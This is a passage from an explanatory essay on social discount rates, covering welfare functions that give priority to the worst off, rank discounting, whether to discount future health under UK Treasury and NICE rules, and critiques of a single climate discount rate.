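risk premium = beta × η × σ²

With η at 2 and σ at 3 percent, a beta of 1 adds 0.18 percentage points to the rate and a beta of −1 subtracts the same amount. Barrage and Nordhaus use a far larger market risk premium for DICE, so their beta of 0.5 adds 2.5 points.

The possibility of disasters can close much of the gap. Freeman and Groom calculate ten-year rates for an economy with a small chance of a severe fall in consumption, assuming a δ of 0.5 percent and normal growth of 2 percent.

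| η | Project that loses value in a disaster | Safe project | Project that gains value in a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72% | 1.41% | 1.15% |
| 1 | 3.01% | 2.26% | 1.65% |
| 1.5 | 4.39% | 3.05% | 1.96% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 3.76% | 2.04% |

At an η of 2, the rate varies by nearly four percentage points depending on the type of project, but no rate in the table is negative. Raising η makes insurance more valuable, but it also increases the discount for normal growth, and over ten years these effects nearly cancel for the insuring project. On this evidence, Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to allow lower rates for projects that pay out in a crisis, but only as an exception.

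Over longer periods, a positive beta can prevent a negative rate altogether. Fleurbaey and Zuber show this in an example where consumption either grows or shrinks at the rate g forever and the project's benefits are proportional to consumption. Uncertain growth pulls the long-run rate down by ηg, and the project's own risk pushes it up by 2g, so that for any η above 1

long-run rate = (2 − η) g

The rate is zero when η is 2 and negative only when η is higher. In the 90/10 example, where growth in the good future is twice as fast as the decline in the bad one, that threshold rises to about 3. If η is 2 in that example, a policy that saves a fixed share of income has a rate of 2.8 percent at a hundred years and 2.1 percent at two hundred, and the rate eventually settles at about 1 percent. The claim that climate policy deserves a negative rate therefore depends heavily on the policy working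 as insurance.

The distant benefits of such a policy can still have a large present value at a positive rate, because a fixed share of income grows with the economy. In the 90/10 example, preventing a loss of 1 percent of everyone's income in 2226 is worth 0.76 percent of income today. An analyst who ignored the 10 percent chance of decline and used the Ramsey formula with 2 percent growth would put it at 0.02 percent, about a fortieth as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from the future in which people are poor, although the policy saves far fewer dollars in that future. So an economist who accepts Nordhaus's positive beta still has reason to care mostly about the worst scenarios, as long as η is above 1 and a long decline is possible.

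## Welfare functions that give priority to the worst off

The long-run rates in the 90/10 example rest on a utilitarian welfare function, which adds up everyone's well-being and averages the total over the possible futures. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) argue that other welfare functions should be considered too. In the utilitarian function, a single parameter, η, sets both aversion to risk and aversion to inequality, so raising one raises the other. Utilitarians are also indifferent to how well-being itself is distributed. They favour giving a dollar to the poor because it does more good there, but they judge an outcome in which Ann has a well-being of 10 and Bob has 0 to be exactly as good as one in which both have 5.

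### The equally distributed equivalent

The alternative begins by finding the equally distributed equivalent of each possible future, the level of well-being which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

E = φ⁻¹(average of φ(uᵢ))

Here uᵢ is person i's well-being, and φ (phi) is a function that rises more and more slowly, so that gains to the worst off count most. The square root is a convenient choice. If Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, the average of the square roots is 1.58, and squaring it gives an E of 2.5. The last step is to average E over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) named the result the expected equally distributed equivalent.

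In each row of the next table, Ann and Bob both have an even chance of 10 and an even chance of 0.

| Risk | Possible results | Average well-being | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Both get 10 or both get 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Independent | Any of the four combinations | 5 | 3.75 |
| Opposite | One gets 10 and the other gets 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

A utilitarian is indifferent among the three. Someone who uses the expected equally distributed equivalent prefers the shared risk, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. If 10 stands for surviving an accident and 0 for dying in it, this person would rather face an even chance that both die than the certainty that exactly one dies. Many people feel the opposite about disasters that could kill everyone. Fleurbaey thinks they are worried about later generations, whose well-being should be counted separately.

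An economist who left out the φ⁻¹ in the formula, which squares the average of the square roots, would score all three rows at 1.58 and a certain 3 for each person at 1.73. She would therefore refuse the shared gamble in favour of 3 each, although both people prefer the gamble and it can't make them unequal.

Another way to bring in equality is to equalise people's prospects instead of their outcomes. Fleurbaey objects with an example in which warming either helps people near the poles and hurts people in the tropics, or does the reverse. If nobody's expected well-being falls, someone who looks only at prospects would call the warming harmless, even though they would agree that either outcome is worse than no warming.

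### What happens to the discount rate

The discount rate depends on how much an extra dollar for a given person raises E. Differentiating the formula gives

u′(cⱼ) × φ′(uⱼ) / (n × φ′(E))

The first factor is the good the dollar does person j, the second is the priority given to j's well-being, and n is the number of people. The term φ′(E) is smaller in better futures, which makes the whole expression larger.

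If the future is certain, n and E are the same for the payer and the recipient and cancel out. What remains is a Ramsey formula with a higher η. For an η above 1, Fleurbaey and Zuber's version of φ gives

r = δ + (η + ε(η − 1)) × g

where δ covers only the chance of extinction and ε (epsilon) measures the extra concern for the worse off. With η at 2 and ε at 1, growth of 1.5 percent a year adds 4.5 points to the rate instead of 3, and a decline of 1 percent subtracts 3 points instead of 2.

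Since ε cannot be negative, the new term can only add to η. British insurance purchases suggest an η of 2.2 for people's own risks, while Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for social decisions. Anyone who accepts both figures cannot use this function, because no permitted ε lowers 2.2 to 1.25.

Uncertainty makes a larger difference, because E then varies from one future to another. Suppose Bob has 0 and a policy would raise him to 1. E rises by 1.83 if Ann has 10, but by only 0.25 if she also has 0. So helping a poor person in a prosperous future is worth more than helping an equally poor person in a future where everybody is poor.

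This nearly removes the effect of decline in the 90/10 example, in which consumption probably grows by 2 percent a year but may shrink by 1 percent. Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate their approach with a logarithmic φ and an η below 1. When η is one half, a dollar's priority within each future is inversely proportional to the recipient's consumption, as it is for a utilitarian with an η of 1. The table applies their formula to a safe benefit a hundred years away, assuming a constant population and no risk of extinction.

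| Welfare function | People counted in E | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, η = 1 | Not needed | 0.92% |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Next 200 years | 1.60% |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Next 1,000 years | 1.98% |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Next 1,000 years, and nine times as many people from the past | 1.32% |

Over a thousand years, E is about 1,700 times as high if consumption grows as if it shrinks. The future with decline therefore has almost no influence on the rate, which is about what it would be if growth were certain. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that this effect can reverse Weitzman's dismal theorem, so that society attends mainly to the good outcomes. Counting past people lowers the rate again, because their well-being is the same in both futures and this narrows the gap in E. If every future contains enough poor people,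 E hardly varies and a dismal result can return.

It is odd that concern for the worst off should lead a government to neglect the future in which everyone is badly off. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that a flood defence helps many people at once. If ten people all have 0 in the bad future, a sea wall that raises them all to 1 increases E by 1. In the good future, where nine people have 10, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 increases E by 0.58. The wall does more good, but it also adds ten times as much well-being, so the reply works only for projects that cost little more when they protect more people.

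They also suggest that climate change may hurt the vulnerable while the rich continue to prosper. In that case, the extra weight on people left behind lowers the discount rate for climate policy. They say better scenarios would be needed to establish this.

### Extinction and the size of the population

The chance of extinction adds to the rate just as it does for a utilitarian, but the number of people who ever live now matters too. Fleurbaey and Zuber favour functions of the form

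αₙ × (E − c₀)

in which αₙ grows with the number of people n, and c₀ is the level of well-being at which adding another equally well-off person makes no difference. If αₙ is n^κ (κ is kappa) and the total population grows at a steady rate, the discount rate rises by about

(1 − κ) × population growth

Population growth adds nothing to the discount rate when κ is 1, as in the total view, and adds its full rate when κ is 0, as in the average view. When κ is 0.5, population growth of 1 percent a year adds half a percentage point, which cuts the present value of a benefit a century away by 39 percent. Because n includes everyone who has ever lived, the addition shrinks if births level off, since the total then grows by a smaller percentage each year.

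Fleurbaey and Zuber argue for the middle ground from principles about new lives, including that a better-off society should set a higher standard for adding people. The middle ground does not by itself avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With κ at one half and c₀ at zero, 10,000 people with a well-being of 10 rank below any population of more than 100 million people with 0.1. To avoid this, αₙ has to stay under a fixed ceiling as n grows. But once αₙ is close to its ceiling, each person's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the discount rate rises by the full rate of population growth, so gains for people in the distant future get less weight.

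### Discounting by rank

The philosopher John Rawls observed that discounting could partly protect poorer early generations from having to save heavily for richer later ones. This works only if later generations really are richer. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, therefore discount by a generation's rank in well-being and ignore its date. They line up the generations from worst off to best off and give each one β times the weight of the one before, where β is below 1:

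W = u(worst off) + β × u(second worst off) + β² × u(third worst off) + …

Suppose one generation has a well-being of 10, another has 20, and β is 0.8. Ordinary discounting gives a total of 26 if the poorer generation comes first and 28 if the richer one does. Rank discounting gives 26 either way, so nobody counts for less because of a late birth. The discount rate is approximately

r = δ × (recipient's rank − payer's rank) / years + ηg

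with δ now measuring how fast the weights fall from one rank to the next. If each generation is richer than the last, rank and date coincide and the result is the Ramsey formula. If each generation is instead 1 percent poorer than the last, Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 percent and η of 2 give a rate of −3.5 percent, compared with −0.5 percent under ordinary discounting.

A person who cares strongly about inequality would thus agree with Nordhaus's gradual policy if she expects growth, but want stronger action than Stern recommends if she expects decline. Zuber and Asheim regard δ and η as two expressions of the same aversion to inequality. Their argument gives people who insist on treating all generations equally a reason to accept a positive δ.

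They also apply the function to a textbook economy without technical progress. If capital earns more than δ, the best plan is to grow until the return falls to δ. If capital already earns less than δ, the best plan under ordinary discounting is to consume some of it and leave later generations poorer, while under rank discounting it is to hold consumption constant forever.

The ranks depend on the consumption of generations that a project doesn't affect. Suppose consumption grows until 2126 and then slowly falls, so that 200 later yearly generations consume more than we do but less than the generation of 2126. The recipients in 2126 are then 300 ranks above us instead of 100, and the δ part of the discount rate for a project that helps them triples from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. Zuber and Asheim concede that the function can also lead governments to make inconsistent choices over time, although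 it doesn't in the two growth models they study.

Zuber and Asheim's function has a further problem if the future is endless. Suppose generation t consumes 1 + 1/t in one history and 1 + 2/t in another. Everyone is better off in the second, but the function ranks the two as equal, because every generation has infinitely many poorer ones after it and so gets no weight. The problem disappears if humanity will end at some point.

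Asheim and Zuber extended rank discounting to populations of different sizes. Their version avoids the Repugnant Conclusion even if every life worth living adds value. If the weight falls by 1 percent with each rank, lives with a well-being of 0.1 total at most 10, however many there are, while ten people with a well-being of 10 each total about 96. Asheim and Zuber (2014) added uncertain outcomes in *Probability adjusted rank-discounted utilitarianism*.

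### People's own choices about risk

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts two principles has to add up individual utilities with fixed weights. The first is to judge risky policies by the expected value of social welfare, and the second is to follow people's own preferences whenever everybody prefers one risky policy to another. The expected equally distributed equivalent conflicts with the second principle. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have 4 for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss because each expects 5 from it. Under the criterion, the toss has a value of 2.5, compared with 4 for the certain option, so a government using it would overrule them.

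Fleurbaey answers that Ann and Bob agree only because they don't know who will win. Everyone knows in advance that one will get 10 and the other 0. If Ann and Bob also knew who would win, they would disagree, and economists normally put people's informed preferences ahead of their uninformed ones. When both will win or both will lose, knowing the result would not make them disagree, and the criterion follows their wishes, since 5 is more than 4. This answer is good when a government imposes the gamble but weaker when Ann and Bob choose to toss the coin themselves. Fleurbaey leaves a full account of responsibility for taking risks to later work.

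### People whom the policy does not affect

His answer to Harsanyi does not cover a gamble that Ann takes alone. Suppose she can have 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or 0, while Bob has 4 whatever happens. Ann prefers the toss, and Bob is unaffected. With the square root, the toss is worth 3.83 and the certain outcome is worth 4, so the criterion ranks the toss lower. If Bob had 0, the figures would be 1.25 and 1, and the criterion would rank the toss higher.

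Everyone who has already died is in Bob's position, so a government's verdict on a risky climate policy could depend on how well medieval peasants lived. Fleurbaey proves that society must use a weighted utilitarian sum if it always accepts favourable risks that a group shares equally and that leave everyone else unaffected, and never chooses a policy that is sure to turn out worse. He calls this "a quite serious challenge" to any aversion to inequality in well-being.

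Fleurbaey replies that people do care whether their descendants will be worse off than their ancestors, and that many principles of sustainability express this concern. An observer can also get information from Bob's well-being about the final distribution that Ann leaves out when she thinks only of herself. Analysts could instead count only present and future people. Their evaluation would then depend on the year they made it, but he expects few reversals in practice, because few decisions affect later generations without affecting the present one.

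Whether to count past people matters more for discount rates than the last reply suggests. In the table for the 90/10 example, adding them lowered the rate from 1.98 to 1.32 percent, which nearly doubles the present value of a benefit in 2126.

### What an official would need to know

Fleurbaey and Zuber's full formula has six terms, some of which measure how an individual's fortunes correlate with everyone else's. To use it, an official needs the probability of each possible future and the distribution of well-being in that future among all the people who will ever live. The formula simplifies to three terms, for extinction, priority and population size, if population size doesn't depend on how rich people are and E is nearly the same in every future. The second condition fails in the 90/10 example unless the official counts a great many people from the past.

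The official also has to decide what a well-being of zero means, which a utilitarian can avoid when everyone exists for certain. With the square root, E is 2.5 below the average when the two levels of well-being are 10 and 0, but only 0.43 below it when they are 20 and 10. If two officials agree about how much better Ann's life is than Bob's but disagree about how good Bob's is, they will put different values on the same sea wall. Fleurbaey and Zuber take the measurement of well-being as given and leave that question to later research.

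## Whether future health should be discounted

Health is the part of well-being that governments most often count directly, and it offers a test of the welfare approach outside climate policy. Suppose a health ministry can give an extra year of healthy life to 50 people now or to 50 people in 2056, at the same cost. At the 3.5 percent rate that Britain long applied to money, the 50 later years count as about 18. At the 1.5 percent rate that HM Treasury set for health in its February 2026 guidance, they count as about 32. At a rate of zero, the ministry should be indifferent between the two.

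### The Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease. It measures the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Early rounds discounted future DALYs at 3 percent a year. Christopher Murray, who led the study, and Arnab Acharya admitted in 1997 that this rate was "entirely arbitrary". They defended it as a compromise between economists who wanted to discount health at market rates and people who would discount it only to spare the present generation an excessive sacrifice.

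Discounting affected how much deaths counted relative to one another. Without it, a death that loses 70 years of healthy life counts seven times as much as one that loses ten. At 3 percent, the 70 years shrink to about 29 and the ten to 8.5, so the first death counts only 3.4 times as much.

Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected in 1997 that a measure of time lost to illness should not depend on when the illness happens. They made an exception only for the chance that future generations won't exist, which would justify a very small discount rate. Murray and his colleagues later accepted the main point, and their 2012 results gave a year of healthy life the same weight whenever someone lives it.

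In their chapter on health, Fleurbaey and Zuber say that moving from a 3 percent discount rate to zero was probably an improvement but went slightly too far. They also reject the two most common arguments against low rates.

### The infinite postponement paradox

Suppose a vaccination programme costs £1 million and gives 50 people an extra healthy year, whenever the government runs it. If a healthy year is worth £20,000, the benefits just cover the cost of starting now. If the government instead puts the money in a fund that earns 3 percent, it can pay for the programme about twice over after 24 years and four times over after 48. Discounting money at 3 percent and health at zero also makes waiting look better, because delay reduces the present value of the cost and leaves that of the benefit unchanged. The same reasoning applies at every later date, so the government never vaccinates anybody.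 Supporters of equal rates conclude that officials have to discount health at the same rate as money.

Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that officials must express the cost and the health benefit in the same unit to judge when to start the programme. Discounting health at a lower rate than money implies that people will be willing to pay more for health in the future. If the rates are 1 percent for health and 3 percent for money, the money value of a healthy year rises by about 2 percent a year. The table shows the vaccination programme's net present value on this basis.

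| Years of delay | Health discounted at 0 percent | Health discounted at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 |
| 25 | £522,000 | £302,000 |
| 50 | £772,000 | £380,000 |
| 100 | £948,000 | £318,000 |
| 200 | £997,000 | £134,000 |

If health is discounted at 1 percent, the best delay before starting the programme is about 55 years. A programme with larger benefits should start sooner. If its benefits were worth £2 million today, the best delay would be about 20 years, and if they were worth £3 million, the government should start at once.

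Fleurbaey and Zuber concede that the paradox remains at a zero rate, but they argue that no government would keep postponing programmes for long. As delays accumulated, people alive today would become worse off relative to later generations, and a welfare function would give today's patients more priority. That would raise the discount rate for health until waiting no longer looked better. This works only if officials recalculate the rate as conditions change, and Fleurbaey and Zuber call the paradox a serious drawback of a rigid zero rate.

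The example also assumes that the government can run the programme only once, but vaccinating children this year usually doesn't prevent it from vaccinating other children in 2056. How much health the money saved by waiting would buy is uncertain, because future medicine could be more or less productive than today's, and a healthier population may be harder to improve. Fleurbaey and Zuber see no reason to expect the two discount rates to be equal, even in a perfectly managed economy, because exchanging present health for future health depends on medical technology as well as on the return to capital.

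### The eradication paradox

The other argument concerns eradicating a disease. Suppose a disease costs the world a million healthy years every year. A ministry can spend its budget on treatment that saves 5 million healthy years over the next decade, or on a campaign with a 1 percent chance of eradicating the disease in 50 years. The campaign's expected gain is 10,000 healthy years a year from then on. Without discounting, that gain exceeds the treatment's after another 500 years and keeps growing without limit, so the ministry should fund the campaign and leave its current patients untreated. At a 3 percent discount rate, the campaign is worth only about 76,000 healthy years today, far less than the treatment.

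Murray and Acharya considered this "the only strong argument for discounting". In 2012 Murray and his colleagues still recognised the problem but no longer wanted to solve it with a discount rate. They preferred to say openly that health policy should consider fairness as well as the total number of healthy years.

Fleurbaey and Zuber think the paradox misdescribes the choice. A ministry can usually move some money from eradication to treatment and accept that eradication will take longer. Suppose the campaign is certain to work, and taking £10 million from it would delay success by a month. The delay would mean the loss of about 83,000 healthy years. If treating patients now with that money would save more healthy years, the ministry should move it. Both quantities are finite, so the ministry can compare them without discounting.

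Their reply to an all-or-nothing choice is that eventual extinction makes the gain finite. This reply is weaker, because a finite gain can still be enormous. With Stern's 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction and no other discounting, the 1 percent chance of eradication is worth about 9.5 million healthy years, nearly twice as much as the treatment. Whether today's patients have a stronger claim depends on how the welfare function compares them with the people who would benefit later.

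### A rate that follows from longer lives

Fleurbaey and Zuber define the social value of an extra year of life as the well-being it adds to a person's life multiplied by the priority society gives to that person's well-being. The discount rate for health is the rate at which this value falls over time.

In their main example, a person's well-being is the number of years she lives multiplied by the utility she gets from a year's consumption. People who consume more therefore gain more from an extra year. Society also gives less priority to people whose well-being is high, and a parameter a measures how quickly that priority falls. If a is 0, everybody's well-being counts the same. If a is 1, a person with twice as much well-being has half the priority. The discount rate is then

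health rate = a × growth of longevity + (a − 1) × growth of the utility of consumption

To apply the formula, suppose consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and its utility is the square root of consumption, so utility grows half as fast. The 0.7 percent in the next table is the average annual growth of world life expectancy, which rose from 34 years in 1913 to 70 in 2012. Fleurbaey and Zuber expect slower growth in future, and the last column assumes 0.3 percent.

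| Priority for the worse off (a) | Health rate if longevity grows 0.7 percent a year | Health rate if it grows 0.3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75% | −0.75% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.15% | 1.35% |

Without any priority for the worse off, the discount rate for health is negative, because people in the future will be richer and get more out of each extra year. When a is 1, consumption doesn't affect the rate, because a richer person gains more from the year but her well-being has less priority, and the two effects cancel exactly. The rate then depends only on longevity, and an extra year counts for less in the future because the people who receive it will already live longer. At a rate of 0.7 percent, a year of life in 2056 counts for 81 percent as much as one now.

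This is why Fleurbaey and Zuber conclude that health should be discounted at a positive but very low rate. The calculation does not use market interest rates. The rate for money is higher than the rate for health because an extra pound does less good to richer people, while an extra year of life does them no less good. In the example, the rate for a single payment of money is 1.5 percentage points above the health rate in every row, which equals the growth rate of consumption.

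Whether the health rate is low depends on a. With square-root utility, an a of 1.5 corresponds to the η of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for money. It gives a health rate of 1.4 percent if longevity keeps growing as it did in the last century. A government that cares more about inequality would use a higher a, and its rate could be above 2 percent. The result also depends on treating well-being as a product. If an extra year adds the same amount to anybody's well-being, and society adds up well-being, the rate is zero.

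Adding 0.7 percent for longer lives to the 0.1 percent discount rate for extinction cuts the eradication campaign's expected gain from 9.5 million healthy years to about 840,000, far below the treatment's 5 million. But this large advantage for today's patients depends on continued growth in longevity, and longevity may not grow indefinitely. If it stopped growing after a century, the rate would drop back to 0.1 percent and the campaign would be worth about 4.8 million healthy years, nearly as much as the treatment.

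The same reasoning applies between people alive today. Thirty years of growth at 0.7 percent a year makes lives 23 percent longer. If this justifies giving a year of life in 2056 only 81 percent of the weight of one now, then a year for someone expected to live to 86 should have 81 percent of the weight of a year for someone expected to live to 70. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept this. They recommend that the Global Burden of Disease study publish versions with a discount rate of around 1 percent and extra weight for people with short lives, and that it change the rate and the weighting together.

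They also describe a coherent defence of the study's zero discount rate. Researchers can treat the total as a statistic about health, like a count of deaths, and not as a guide to what a minister should fund. The paradoxes then do not arise, because both concern spending decisions. A ministry that used the total to divide its budget could not use this defence.

### Putting a price on health and discounting the price

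Britain's separate health rate was 1.5 percent, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference and 1 percent for catastrophic risk. It left out the 2 percent wealth effect included in the standard 3.5 percent rate. Like the standard rate, it declined in steps after 30 years. Fleurbaey and Zuber's rate is also low, but it comes entirely from longer lives.

Freeman and Groom advised the Treasury to replace the health rate. They accept that it is "not strictly incorrect", but think that a special rate makes it harder to treat all public bodies consistently. They want officials to convert health into money in each year, let its price rise over time, and discount the result at the same rate as everything else. Dividing the growth of the price by the discount on money gives the weight of a future healthy year:

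weight = ((1 + growth in the price of health) / (1 + discount rate))^years

| Method | Weight of a healthy year in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Separate health rate of 1.5 percent | 64% |
| 3.5 percent, price rising 2 percent a year | 65% |
| 3 percent, price rising 2 percent a year | 75% |
| 3 percent, price rising 1.5 percent a year | 64% |
| 3 percent, price rising 0.75 percent a year | 52% |
| 3 percent, constant price | 41% |

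Freeman and Groom say that a price rising at 2 percent would make no material difference to current practice, and the first two rows show this for the old main rate of 3.5 percent. At their new rate of 3 percent, the same price growth gives future health noticeably more weight than before. Keeping the old result would require price growth of about 1.5 percent, which is also their forecast for consumption growth.

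How fast the price of health should rise depends on how willingness to pay for it responds to income, which Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to estimate. If income grows by 1.5 percent and willingness to pay grows at the same rate, the price rises by 1.5 percent. If willingness to pay responds half as strongly, the price rises by 0.75 percent. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's example with square-root utility, an extra year of life is always worth two years' consumption, so its price grows as fast as consumption.

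A price for health that rises with income doesn't on its own make the lives of richer generations more valuable, though some people will dislike it because it seems to. A pound counts for less when richer people receive it, and the rising price offsets this part of the discount. The method also avoids the postponement paradox by putting costs and health in one unit, as Fleurbaey and Zuber recommend.

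The weakness of the new method is that it is easier to misapply. Under the old method, an official only had to use the right table of discount factors to give future health its proper weight. Now the official must also remember to raise the price of health. Forgetting to do so gives a healthy year in 2056 a weight of 41 percent instead of 64, and checking the discount rate will not expose the mistake. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that the Treasury's central guidance on such price adjustments needs updating.

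### The Treasury's decision and NICE

The Treasury has since cut its main rate to 3 percent. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman is a professor, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Those totals do not show whether the Treasury will keep its separate health rate. If it does, a healthy year in 2056 will still count for 64 percent of one now. If it instead adopts the review's method, the weight will depend on the rate of price growth it chooses.

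Neither outcome automatically changes how the National Health Service chooses medicines, because the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends the treatments the service should pay for, has its own rules. Maloney and Afentou explain in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* that NICE discounts both costs and health at 3.5 percent and allows 1.5 percent only in exceptional cases, such as some treatments that may cure a disease.

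A healthy year gained in 2056 has therefore counted 1.8 times as much in a government department's appraisal of cleaner air as in NICE's appraisal of a drug. The health department discussed the rate with the Treasury and NICE, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, but NICE decided against a general change in its 2022 review of methods. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* records that when an MP asked the Treasury whether it would raise the difference with NICE, it replied that NICE was an independent body.

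It is also unclear what NICE's rate is supposed to represent. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among consultants published in November 2026, Hayden Holmes raises this question and adds that people cannot save health as they can money. If NICE chose 3.5 percent simply to match the Treasury's main rate, it has a reason to move to 3 percent. If it accepts the Treasury's argument that the wealth effect does not apply to health, it has a reason to choose a much lower rate.

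The difference matters most for a treatment that has a high one-time cost and works for decades. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1. From April 2026, its standard threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. One example is a gene therapy that adds half a QALY in each of the next 40 years, judged at £35,000 per QALY.

| Rate for health | QALYs after discounting | Highest acceptable price |
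|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 10.7 | £374,000 |
| 3 percent | 11.6 | £405,000 |
| 1.5 percent | 15.0 | £524,000 |

Copying the Treasury's new main rate would raise the acceptable price by about 8 percent. Following the review's full method would raise it by about 40 percent, provided that NICE also let the value of a QALY rise by 1.5 percent a year. If NICE held its threshold constant, it would be using the review's discount rate without the growth in the value of a QALY that justifies applying that rate to health. At the higher price, the extra £150,000 for each patient would come out of a fixed health budget, and so from other people's treatment.

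## When a single rate cannot measure welfare

The British review would discount health and money at one rate by letting the price of health rise. This works for a gene therapy or a vaccination programme, because neither makes the country as a whole noticeably richer or poorer. A global emissions policy might have such an effect, and then its present value can be badly wrong even if every number in the discount rate is right.

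### Large changes

The welfare approach values a small project by multiplying each future gain by the good that one more unit of consumption would do the recipient at her existing level of consumption. Each further unit does her a little less good, and a present value calculation leaves out this decline. Present value is therefore a first-order approximation to the change in welfare. It replaces the utility function with its tangent line at her existing level of consumption.

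Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption and a person's consumption starts at 1, where marginal utility is also 1. Present value applies that marginal utility to every unit she gains or loses. If a policy raises her consumption to 2, present value gives a gain of 1, but her utility rises by only 0.69. If her consumption falls to 0.5, present value gives a loss of 0.5, but her utility falls by 0.69. Present value therefore overstates large gains and understates large losses, and the errors grow with η.

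| Fall in consumption | Loss by the straight line | Actual loss if η = 1 | Actual loss if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.111 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 4.00 |

For modest changes in consumption, the percentage error is roughly η/2 times the percentage change. With the η of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend, a 5 percent change produces an error of about 3 percent, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties in an appraisal.

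The relevant percentage is the share of their own consumption that the affected people gain or lose, so a project can be small for a country and large for a village. If everyone consumes the same amount, a storm that takes half a year's consumption from one person in a hundred reduces the country's consumption by 0.5 percent, as does a tax that takes 0.5 percent from everyone. The two losses have the same present value, but with logarithmic utility the loss of well-being from the storm is 38 percent larger.

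When a policy is large, the analyst must also choose which future to start from. Suppose δ is zero, utility is logarithmic, and people in 2126 will consume twice as much as we do without a climate policy and four times as much with it. An analyst who starts from the future without the policy discounts at 0.7 percent a year and values the gain to one person in 2126 at a full year of our consumption. An analyst who starts from the future with the policy discounts at 1.4 percent and values the loss from scrapping it at half a year of our consumption. Both use the Ramsey formula correctly, but the actual difference in well-being, valued at our marginal utility, is worth 0.69 of a year of our consumption, which lies between their answers.

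The alternative is to skip the discount rate on money and compare the two futures directly:

change in welfare = sum over people and years of [u(consumption with the policy) − u(consumption without it)] / (1 + δ)^t

The analyst then averages the result over the possible futures and, if ministers want a figure in pounds, finds the sum today that would change welfare by the same amount. Climate economists already do something similar with models such as DICE, which finds the path of emissions cuts that maximises total discounted well-being. The discount rate on money comes out of the calculation.

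### Steady growth and the 2 percent rate

A single rate can also fail for small policies. Mertens and Rubinchik (2017), in *Discounting and welfare evaluation of policies*, assume that discounting is informative about welfare only if it is the derivative of a social welfare function. That derivative measures how much welfare changes when a policy slightly alters the path of the economy. They prove that it can be a net present value only if the path without the policy is stationary. An economy on such a path may grow, but it must grow in the same way at every date.

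Britain's recent path isn't stationary, because growth in consumption per person fell from 2.9 percent a year between 1975 and 2000 to 0.8 percent between 2000 and 2025. With logarithmic utility and a δ of zero, these growth rates are also the right discount rates for the two periods. Seen from 1975, a single rate of about 1.8 percent gives the correct weight to a pound in 2025, but it overvalues a pound in 2000 by 29 percent. For small policies, a government can fix this by using different rates for different periods.

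For a stationary path, Mertens and Rubinchik use a growth model with overlapping generations to calculate the discount rate that is fair between generations. It equals the growth rate of consumption per person, roughly 2 percent a year for the United States. The Ramsey formula gives the same rate when δ is zero and η is 1. At this rate, a 1 percent gain in a person's consumption counts equally whichever generation receives it.

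The fair rate generally differs from the interest rate, even in a "golden rule" economy, which saves just enough to sustain the highest possible consumption per person. The interest rate in that economy equals the growth rate of consumption per person plus that of the population. If these are 2 and 1 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent and the fair rate is 2 percent. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is then worth about $52,000 today at the interest rate and $138,000 at the fair rate. A gap between the market and welfare rates therefore doesn't always mean that people save too much or too little.

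### Tarsney's case against a climate discount rate

Tarsney would abandon the social discount rate for climate policy. He lists the conditions under which ηg would measure a policy's effect on well-being. The derivation of the Ramsey formula already assumes equal consumption and small changes. In addition, growth would have to be constant and the same everywhere, η would have to be constant, and people would have to get the same well-being from a given level of consumption, now and in the future. Relative prices would have to be stable, and the policy could not affect the size of the population. None of these conditions has come close to holding for long.

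Tarsney accepts that every economic model simplifies, but he thinks these simplifications leave out the main costs of warming. If climate change only made ordinary goods a little scarcer, it would be unexpectedly benign, because people in a richer world would hardly miss them. People worry about disease, displacement, hunger among those who are still poor, lost species and a small chance of catastrophe, and growth in average consumption doesn't make these matter less.

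Tarsney accepts Fleurbaey and Zuber's result that the long-run discount rate approaches the one for the poorest people in the worst future. But he argues that without steady growth, the number of years until a benefit arrives no longer indicates how rich the recipient will be. In his example, one person will receive a unit of consumption in 50 years and another in 100, and both will consume half as much as the donor. With η at 1, the unit does each of them twice as much good as it would have done the donor. As a yearly discount rate, that is −1.4 percent for the first person and −0.7 percent for the second. Applying these rates over 50 and 100 years brings both values back to 2, so the analyst has converted a simple comparison into a rate and back.

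Fleurbaey and Zuber could answer that their own test also gives 2 for each person, and that they already call the yearly rate a convention. The convention is still useful, since a government can compare −0.7 percent with the return on a project. But Tarsney is right that such rates can easily lead to mistakes. An official who found −1.4 percent in a manual and applied it to the second person would value the unit at 4 instead of 2.

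Time is also a better guide to wealth than Tarsney allows, because centuries may pass before the poorest people in the worst future dominate the rate. Until then, the rate still depends on the likelier futures, in which people get richer each year.

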